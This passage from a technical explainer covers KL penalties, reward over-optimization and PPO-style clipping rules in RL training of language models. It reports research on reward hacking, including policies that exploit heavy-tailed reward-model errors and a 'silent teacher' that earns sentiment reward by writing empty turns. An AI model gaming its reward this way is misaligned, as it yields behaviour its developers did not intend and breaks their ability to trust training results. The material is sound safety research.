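FRPO, which includes the later KL that a token-by-token loss omits, has had mixed results so far. Yao and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem from AIME 2024. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the rate was 64% with FRPO, 51% with the usual penalty in the loss and 53% with no penalty. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate was highest with the usual penalty, at 47%, compared with 41% with FRPO and 29% with no penalty. In a separate test on their smallest model, the reverse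 KL worked better than the forward KL.

A penalty can also keep training from failing when the samples are older. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, using samples from a policy well behind the one being trained. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, at a β of only 0.005.

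k3 is riskier when the code applies it to a whole response at once. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, had to do this because diffusion language models fill in masked tokens in no fixed order and so have no ordinary next-token probabilities. If the policy makes a response 20 nats less likely than the reference does, δ is e²⁰, or about 485 million. When they trained on Sudoku, the run with k3 stagnated, the run with k1 collapsed, and only the run with k2 learned steadily.

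### Reading older ablations of the penalty

These results imply that papers comparing training with and without "the KL penalty" have tested different things. InstructGPT and other PPO-based work put k1 in the reward, so their experiments tested the reverse KL. Experiments with standard GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, tested a token-by-token forward KL, usually without the importance weight when the samples came from an earlier version of the policy. Experiments with k1 in the loss tested only the effect of added noise, with no penalty.

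If GRPO works better without its penalty, that is therefore evidence about k3 in the loss at a particular β. The result probably also applies to the reverse KL in short runs that stay near the reference, where Tang and Munos found little difference between the two penalties. It is weaker evidence about the reverse KL in long runs that move far from the reference, because the two penalties favor different policies there.

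Readers often can't tell which penalty a paper used from the name of its training library. Three popular libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, have settings that select k1 in the reward (listed by Shah and colleagues), so two papers that used the same library may have tested different regularizers. The training log may not be enough either, because with fresh samples k1 gives the correct KL on average even when it is placed in the loss, where it does nothing to limit that KL.

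## What a small KL distance does and does not guarantee

A low KL from the reference model is some evidence that training left a policy mostly unchanged. It limits how common any one behavior can become, but the limit is loose for behavior that the reference almost never shows.

### From nats to probabilities

Divide the possible responses to a prompt into those that show some behavior and those that don't. If the reference shows it with probability q and the policy with probability p, the KL between them is at least

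p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ].

The KL equals this minimum when the policy keeps the reference's proportions within each group. Setting the expression equal to a KL budget and solving for p gives the highest probability the budget allows.

Always answering correctly a question that the reference gets right 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats. The same divergence allows the policy to show a behavior in 38% of its responses that the reference shows once in a million, since 0.38 × 12.85 − 0.62 × 0.48 is about 4.6.

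| Probability under the reference | Ceiling at 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 4.6 nats | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 38% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 25% | 52% |

A limit on KL caps how often the trained model can produce a given behavior. The cap is roughly the limit divided by ln(1/q), where q is the behavior's probability under the reference model, so making the behavior a thousand times rarer in the reference model lowers the cap by only a third or so. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million behavior stays below 1%, the KL for the whole response would have to stay under about 0.08 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats allows the behavior in up to 63% of responses.

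A reported KL is also usually an average over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest, so a behavior that matters only in unusual situations may be able to become much more likely than the average suggests. The only absolute guarantee of a finite KL is that a response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the policy. This rarely helps with language models, because they give every response a nonzero probability.

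These ceilings are worst cases, and how close a policy comes to them depends on the reward and the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 4.6 nats for n = 270. But choosing the best of 270 responses can't make any response more than 270 times as likely, so the probability of the one-in-a-million behavior can rise to at most 0.027%.

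### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy's KL divergence increases. Human judgments were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses instead. The researchers used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, measuring KL from the supervised fine-tuned model that RL started from.

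With d for the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d · (a − b · ln d) for RL,

where a and b are fitted constants. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The formulas imply that the whole gain has disappeared at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for RL. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so tolerated more optimization. RL also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, which led Gao and colleagues to warn against using KL to compare different methods.

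Gao and colleagues ran most of their RL without a KL penalty. When they added one to the reward, the gold score still depended only on the KL the policy had reached. The penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used a similar set-up in which a large reward model provided the true reward. Their starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the median score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the penalty was compared with a full unpenalized run and not with one stopped at its peak, which might have scored as well as the penalized run.

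*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The RL formula fit these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. A KL budget of K nats limits the gain in true reward to σ√(2K). The amount of data imposes a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The smaller limit applies, so the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for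 each tenfold increase.

They tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The policies came from best-of-n and from reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt, so the rule has not been tested on policies trained with RL.

A large KL doesn't necessarily mean a worse policy, either. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give lower scores to the responses that best-of-n selection picked, while still matching the preference data. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO with the same reward and no KL penalty produced a policy that performed well despite being far from the reference.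 *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly subtracts a penalty from the reward of atypical responses in best-of-n. Both approaches correct the reward where it is unreliable, whereas a KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference, including beneficial ones.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

The reward-tilted reference is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by w = exp(r/β)/Z. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the change in average true quality from the reference equals the covariance, under the reference, between true quality and w. When β is small, w is concentrated on the few top-scoring responses, so the change depends on whether those responses are good or the reward model has misjudged them.

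*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true value plus an error and examines how often the error is extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a policy copies the reference, except that with probability 10/t it gives a response whose error exceeds t. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The policy's KL divergence from the reference depends on how heavy the error's tail is.

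| Threshold t | How often the policy exploits the error | KL if the tail is t⁻³ | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, t⁻³, the policy can keep the same extra reward while its KL falls toward zero. Its true value stays close to the reference's, because it behaves like the reference almost all the time. In the formula for the optimum, Z is infinite at every β, so no KL coefficient is large enough to fix the problem. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises true value indefinitely.

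The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that RL will find them. And if the reward is bounded, as with a checker that outputs 0 or 1, the average reward can't grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 7B-chat, so using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

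Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't make quality fall, so the curves of Gao and colleagues remain unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. For instance, if a reward model is accurate for excellent and terrible responses but noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores mostly go to mediocre responses that it overrates by chance, and no choice of KL coefficient will separate these from good responses.

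### Limiting the probability ratio

Another approach is to limit the ratio π/ρ itself instead of the average of its logarithm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed an agent called a quantilizer in work announced by MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer ranks actions from a trusted distribution by score, keeps the top fraction, and picks from that fraction at random.

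A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely. Its KL is ln 100, again 4.6 nats, but the probability of the one-in-a-million behavior now rises to at most one in 10,000. The average of any nonnegative measure of harm also rises at most 100-fold, however wrong the score is.

The same limit applies to rare successes. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, this quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a system that imitates human Sudoku players too poorly to finish a puzzle. A quantilizer built on that system will usually fail too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the fraction. Shrinking the fraction seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

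The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between the two. It averages π/ρ over the policy's samples and subtracts 1. The policy that always gets the 1% question right has a divergence of 99. Under that budget, a one-in-a-million behavior can reach a probability of only about 1%. Reaching 38% would require a divergence of about 144,000.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the chi-squared divergence is the right one for an imperfect reward model. The reward model's average error under the policy can't exceed its root-mean-square error under the reference multiplied by √(1 + χ²). In the heavy-tailed example, the exploit with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, which grows with t. Under a combined KL and chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely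 as it is under the reference, where R is the range of the reward. Under a KL penalty alone, the factor can be exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and about 22,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If proxy and truth have a correlation of c under the reference, the true gain in standard deviations is at least

(1/c) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²) ].

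Suppose the correlation c is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Sampling from the better half of the responses gives a proxy gain of 0.80 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, so the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.25. Sampling from the top 1% gives a proxy gain of 2.67 but a square-root term of 5.97, so the bound no longer guarantees any true gain. The true gain may still be large, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee it.

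In the RLHF test, the best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' spread of 0.27 across random seeds. The larger gains came in simulated control tasks, from comparing the situations that policies reach instead of their actions. In an insulin-dosing task, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Comparing situations instead of actions makes a difference for a model that uses tools over many steps, but not for one that writes a single response.

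### When the reference is only an imitation

The value of even a tight KL limit depends on the quality of the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to a model that imitates people without staying close to the people themselves.

Part of the problem is that KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL to the imitator but infinite KL to the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does. If the policy's KL to the imitator can be as high as 1 nat, the policy can take the action 30% of the time. Pretraining minimizes the KL from people to the model, which only weakly penalizes the model for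 writing things that people would never write.

The main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has never encountered. It uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives an explanation with an L-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. For any event that has never happened, each hypothesis about how people behave is matched by another that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.

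The twin's program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the event, the reward function, the target level of reward and a search procedure. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both hypotheses have predicted all past data equally well, so no amount of data changes that ratio. Once the event happens, the imitator must assign a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the person now pursuing reward. An RL policy can adopt that behavior while adding at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, of KL divergence from the imitator. If Δ were 30, this would add at most 21 nats over the rest of the policy's existence, even if the people it imitates would never act that way. On the conditioning hypothesis, such a policy could even count as a predictor of a person who had suddenly changed.

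More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

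### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then tested part of the argument on a real model. They trained a policy to write the teacher's side of a conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's side and also served as the reference. A small sentiment model scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. An ordinary KL penalty proved hard to tune, so they built a policy network that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the policy had learned too little.

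With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short turns fit more replies into the episode. The first few empty turns used much of the KL budget. Later ones added little KL divergence, because Mixtral assigns high probability to continuing a pattern in the transcript. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent only part of the time.

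When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the episodes without raising the KL budget. Empty replies did not become less common, and with the 20-nat budget they became more common. A policy can therefore have a low KL per token and still behave completely differently, so they advise developers to monitor the total KL.

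They also argue that the policy moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain, and they doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. This is a guess about the training data. The argument is also weaker if the policy falls silent only some of the time, since 10 nats can raise a far rarer behavior to 50%.

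### A reference that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help.

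With a suitable setting, the set includes the truth with high probability. When it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The KL from the policy to the imitator is then at least as large as the KL from the policy to the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues tested no approximation of it. They consider an ensemble of models a possible step, but are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method would also make it harder for a policy to take good actions that no human would have thought of.

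### How well the theorem fits real models

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a trained network could give simple, unseen behaviors more or less probability than the theorem requires. The Mixtral result suggests that real models give simple patterns non-negligible probability. It doesn't test the rest of the theorem, because the episodes involved no unprecedented event, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

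RL also has to find the low-KL policy, and PPO would almost never sample a behavior with a probability of e⁻²⁰ all at once. The policy could learn silence because it could do so one empty reply at a time, with a reward along the way. A plan that earns a reward only when complete would be much harder to find by sampling, unless the model could already reason its way to it.

Other differences make practice less safe than the setting of the theorem. The theorem's budget covers everything the agent ever does, whereas an RLHF penalty applies to each response separately, so the model can depart from the reference anew in every conversation. The theorem also assumes that the reference is a pure imitator, so it does not cover fine-tuned references. A safety-trained reference may start with a lower probability of harmful behavior, but this would only slightly tighten any bound on safety drift that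 rests on KL alone.

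## Trust regions and clipping: limits on each update

The KL ceilings above apply to a policy's distance from the reference model. PPO and GRPO also limit how far each update moves the policy from the sampling policy, but these limits don't restrict how far it moves over many updates.

### How small steps add up

Suppose every update moves the policy by 0.001 nats and a run makes 1,000 updates. The total depends on the directions of the updates, because KL behaves like a squared length when changes are small. Write r for the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. By an expansion that Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*,

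KL ≈ ½ E[ (r − 1)² ],

where the average is over responses from the old policy. Doubling every change in probability therefore quadruples the KL. At 0.001 nats, a typical response becomes about 4.5% more or less likely.

If the updates point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, and the run ends about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 nat from its start. If they all point the same way, their lengths add, and the formula gives 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 nats. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of updates raises the total from about 1 nat to about 11.

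The formula holds only while r stays near 1, so the figure of 1,000 nats is an extrapolation. In the one-token example, with a reference of (0.5, 0.5), about 35 aligned steps of 0.001 nats make A nearly certain. The formula gives that policy a KL of 1.2 nats from the reference, but the true KL is 0.69 nats, the maximum in this example. The KL can grow much larger over a response of thousands of tokens, because each token can add to it.

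Real training falls somewhere between the two cases, since the reward keeps pushing in some directions while sampling noise partly cancels.

### TRPO's constraint and PPO's clip

RL limits each update because it reuses old samples. The code estimates how well a changed policy π would do from responses generated by the sampling policy μ. To do this, it multiplies each token's advantage (how far the response's reward exceeds the baseline) by the importance weight described earlier, the ratio r = π/μ. This estimate ignores that changing an early token's probability also changes which text comes later, so it is accurate only while π is close to μ.

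*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, maximizes the estimate subject to an explicit limit on the divergence between the two policies. The limit applies to the update as a whole, so no token loses its gradient. Enforcing it requires information about how the divergence curves as the parameters change, which takes too much computation to obtain for large models.

The theory behind TRPO guarantees an improvement when the estimated gain exceeds an error term. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived a version for language models. For rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of T tokens, the error is at most 2T(T − 1)D², where D is the largest total variation at any token, meaning the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Keeping this bound below 0.01 in a 1,000-token response would require D to stay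 under about 0.00007. The paper's own limits are 0.15 and 0.2, more than two thousand times larger, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these limits work in practice, although it does explain why large updates are risky.

PPO replaces the constraint with a clip. For each token, Schulman and colleagues maximize

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where A is the advantage. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage loses it once the ratio falls below 0.8. A token with a ratio of 1.5 and a negative advantage keeps its gradient, because lowering its probability brings the policy back toward μ.

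At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect until later updates on the same batch. Even then, it only stops a token's own gradient from moving its ratio further from 1. It doesn't bring the ratio back, and the gradients of other tokens can still move it further because all tokens share the same parameters. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the clip as removing an incentive to leave the old policy. According to *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), PPO without a KL term also loses TRPO's guarantee of improvement.

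PPO's other variant replaces the clip with a KL penalty between successive policies. It doubles the penalty coefficient β when the KL exceeds 1.5 times a target, and halves it when the KL falls below the target divided by 1.5. Every token keeps its gradient, but the penalty offsets more of it as the policy moves away from the previous one.

GRPO adopts PPO's clip and gives every token in a response the same advantage. Tokens with ratios above 1.2 in a correct answer, or below 0.8 in a wrong one, therefore lose their gradient whether or not they helped produce the answer.

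### Changing what the clip removes

DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With this change, called clip-higher, tokens in good responses keep their gradient when their ratios are between 1.2 and 1.28. The change is meant to keep the policy from settling too early on a few options. Under the old limit, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to only about 0.012 per batch before the token lost its gradient, while a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1. The new limit lets the rarer token reach about 0.0128, which is still a small change.

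Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips whole responses instead of tokens. Its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios,

s = [ π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ]^(1/T),

and its limits are only a few ten-thousandths either side of 1. When s crosses the relevant limit, every token in the response loses its gradient. Suppose the upper limit is 1.0004. If each of 1,000 tokens in a good response has become 0.05% more likely, GSPO discards the whole response, whereas GRPO would keep every token. But in a 20,000-token response, a single token can become 100 times as likely and raise s only to 1.0002, so nothing loses its gradient.

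The AI company MiniMax introduced CISPO, which keeps every token in the update. The gradient of r·A is r·A·∇ln π, so a token with a ratio of 100 would normally count 100 times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. CISPO caps that multiplier, at 3 in one version Qi and colleagues tested. The cap limits how strongly any one token affects an update, but a token's probability can keep moving in the same direction as long as the reward favors it.

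### Rare tokens and common tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that the probability ratio is the wrong measure of change when most tokens are very unlikely at any given point. If a token in a correct answer rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100 and it loses its gradient, although less than 0.1% of the probability has moved. At a 20% increase per batch, this would take 26 batches, and the policy would have to sample the token in each of them. A token in a wrong answer can fall from 0.99 to 0.80 and keep its gradient, because its ratio is 0.81, although 19% of the probability has moved.

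The tokens that clipping removes from the update can matter for reasoning. In a GRPO run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", as well as ordinary words like "the".

Their alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces PPO's limit on the ratio with a limit on how far the next-token distribution moves. A token loses its gradient only if that distribution has already moved more than δ from the sampling policy's and, as in PPO, the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. The simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one, which reduces the total variation to |π − μ|. At δ = 0.15, the rare token in the example keeps its gradient and the common one loses it. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

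The first test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so stable training should have brought its accuracy on them close to 100%. DPPO nearly reached that level. CISPO and a policy gradient with no limit both collapsed, even with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶. Qi and colleagues then added the weakest mask they could find that kept the unlimited method stable. In wrong answers, it removed updates to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which made up no more than 0.5% of updates.

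In five larger set-ups using Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clip-higher and reached higher scores on the AIME competitions. GRPO collapsed in one set-up and CISPO in another.

These results support looser limits on rare tokens more clearly than tighter limits on common ones. Most of the larger runs with the total-variation version used a threshold of 0.2, which allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. That threshold is never stricter than PPO's lower limit of 0.8 on the probability ratio, because a token that loses more than 0.2 in probability always loses more than 20% of what it had. Ordinary clipping would also block the harmful updates in the small test, since a fall of 0.5 at least halves a token's probability. The KL version of DPPO, with a threshold of 0.05 nats, is stricter and blocks the fall to 0.80. Qi and colleagues isolated the effect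 of rare tokens more directly by removing the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model then learned substantially faster.

Experiments with DPPO also show that well-controlled steps don't prevent over-optimization. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses automatically. After 150 steps of DPPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. By step 450 the reward had risen from 51 to 70, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

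### Later rules for measuring the step

Several follow-ups appeared between June and October 2026. The first three share at least one author with the DPPO paper.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes DPPO for applying the same threshold at every position. A change to an early token affects all the text after it, so its contribution to the error bound grows with the number of tokens still to come. The paper's method, CPPO, uses a threshold that starts at 0.15 for most models and loosens to about 0.19 by the end of the response. It also keeps a running average of the divergence and tightens the limit when that average exceeds a budget. Assigning the same thresholds to positions at random worked worse, which suggests that the order matters.

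On three years of AIME problems, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% with CPPO, 49.2% with DPPO and 38.2% with GRPO with clip-higher. CISPO collapsed on that model but beat DPPO by 0.6 to 1 percentage point on the three smaller ones. Each score comes from the run's checkpoint that did best on the test problems, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace DPPO's cutoff with a gradual weight. When an update moves a token away from the sampling policy, their method, DRPO, multiplies that token's gradient by 1 − |π − μ|/δ. The weight shrinks to zero when |π − μ| reaches δ and becomes negative beyond that, which should pull the token back. In all six set-ups, DRPO matched or beat the best competing method and did better than a plain KL penalty toward the sampling policy.

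But the explanation doesn't fit the reported setting. The threshold is 12.5, and a probability can't change by more than 1, so the weight never falls below 0.92 and the gradient never reverses. Either the code uses a different scale from the formula, or something other than the corrective pull produced the gains.

PPO's test of direction has a weakness too, which Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) address in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*. The test uses only the sampled token, but raising one token's probability lowers all the others, and some of those may already be too high. An update can therefore move the sampled token away from the sampling policy while bringing the full distribution closer to it. Their rule instead predicts whether the next step will increase the total divergence. The two rules differed on 82 of the about 1,435 tokens per batch that had crossed the threshold.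 Among the disputed tokens that each rule kept, divergence then grew for 34.2% under the new rule and 36.9% under the old one, a small improvement.

Cai and colleagues, a separate group, compared many of these rules on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. None of the runs used a KL penalty toward a reference model. The table gives average scores, in percent, on four mathematics competitions and four sets of programming problems.

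| Method | What it limits | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token ratio, 0.8 to 1.2 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO's clip | Token ratio, with a higher upper limit | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| GSPO | Average ratio of the response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| CISPO | Weight of each token's gradient | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DPPO | Change in the token's probability | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Best rule found | Token's log-ratio times its old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

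The best rule, like DPPO, gives rare tokens more freedom. At the setting used, it also allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which again suggests that the gain comes from rare tokens. The ranking isn't settled. CISPO trails DPPO by 8.5 points in mathematics here, but Mao and colleagues found CISPO slightly ahead on the same base model, with shorter responses and different test problems. DPPO's large lead over GRPO in mathematics also nearly disappears in programming.

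### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

So far μ has been an older version of the policy, but it can differ from π even when both have the same parameters. Developers usually generate responses with an inference engine built for speed and compute gradients with a separate training engine. These engines round numbers differently and perform operations in different orders. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

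If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the training engine gives it 0.03, the ratio is 1.5 before any update. In a good response, PPO's clip would remove that token's gradient immediately. The ratio in the objective is then a product of two factors,

π_new / μ = ( π_new / π_old ) × ( π_old / μ ),

where π_new and π_old come from the training engine and μ from the inference engine. The first factor measures the update and the second measures the mismatch.

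Many open-source implementations recompute π_old and clip only the first factor. Qi and colleagues found that this let the mismatch grow until training collapsed, and that DPPO also collapsed when they made the same change to it. They recommend measuring from the probabilities that the inference engine recorded, which also saves about a quarter of the training compute by skipping the recomputation. Zhou and colleagues tested two set-ups with 8-bit numbers, which widen the gap between the engines. GRPO with clip-higher collapsed in both, while the divergence-based masks stayed stable.

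Asynchronous sampling, in which a system keeps generating responses while training continues, adds a further gap between the policy that generates the responses and the policy being trained. A long response may start under one version of the parameters and finish under another.

One remedy is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies a token's gradient by the mismatch ratio but caps the multiplier. The cap limits the noise from tokens with huge ratios but biases the gradient. In a small test by Qi and colleagues, this method made training collapse sooner. They suspect that it mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. Their larger runs, including those with DPPO, still used it, with the multiplier capped at 5.

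IcePop, from the Ling team at Ant Group, drops a token when the mismatch ratio falls outside an interval such as 0.5 to 5. It would drop a token with a ratio of 10, for example, which truncation would keep at a reduced weight. The reasoning is that such a large disagreement between engines makes the token's gradient unreliable.

Other methods set an interval for ln(π/μ), where doubling and halving a token's probability are equally far from zero. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with this rule, removing the gradient of any token outside the interval regardless of its advantage. Unlike PPO's clip, this also discards updates that would move the token back inside the interval. Moonshot combined the rule with a penalty on the squared log-ratio. Yao, Zhou and colleagues also tested that penalty and found it harder to tune than their own.

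Developers can reduce the mismatch directly by using higher precision, or by recording which subnetworks processed each token during generation and reusing them in training. Neither measure helps with samples from an outdated policy.

### Long episodes with tools

An agent that uses tools may write tens of thousands of tokens in one episode, and small differences between the current policy and the sampling policy compound with each token. If each of 30,000 tokens has become 0.05% more likely, the whole episode is about 3 million times as likely as it was under the sampling policy. The worst-case error in the bound by Qi and colleagues grows with the square of the episode's length, so it is about 900 times larger for 30,000 tokens than for 1,000.

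Early differences between policies matter more when the environment responds to their actions. Suppose the sampling policy edited the wrong file at the start of a programming task and spent the rest of the episode repairing the damage. A policy that has since learned to open the right file would rarely need to make those repairs, yet they account for most of the tokens it trains on from that episode. Token-by-token ratios can't correct for this because they compare the two policies only in contexts the older one reached. The product of the ratios over the whole episode could, but it is too noisy to use.

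Long episodes also make samples older. A test suite or a slow website can hold up one episode for minutes. Waiting for it leaves hardware idle, but if training continues on shorter episodes in the meantime, the slow episode's tokens come from a policy many updates behind the current one.

The theory is stronger than the direct evidence from tool use. CPPO's largest gain over DPPO came in the runs with the longest responses, as Mao and colleagues expected, but these runs also used the largest model and involved mathematics problems without tools. Moonshot reported that its log-ratio interval was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

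For a developer training such an agent, distance from the sampling policy is the more urgent problem because it can end the run, and the failure is obvious from the falling reward. Distance from the reference model, however, can grow while the reward keeps rising. A rule that prevents collapse also allows longer training, which gives the policy more updates in which to move away from the reference.

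## Why reasoning-RL recipes dropped the penalty

Open recipes for training reasoning models dropped the KL penalty within about a year. DeepSeek's RL recipe for mathematics had a sizeable penalty in February 2024, and by March 2025 three widely copied recipes had none. The developers' reasons vary in quality, and few developers tested removing the penalty separately from other changes.

### From 0.04 to zero

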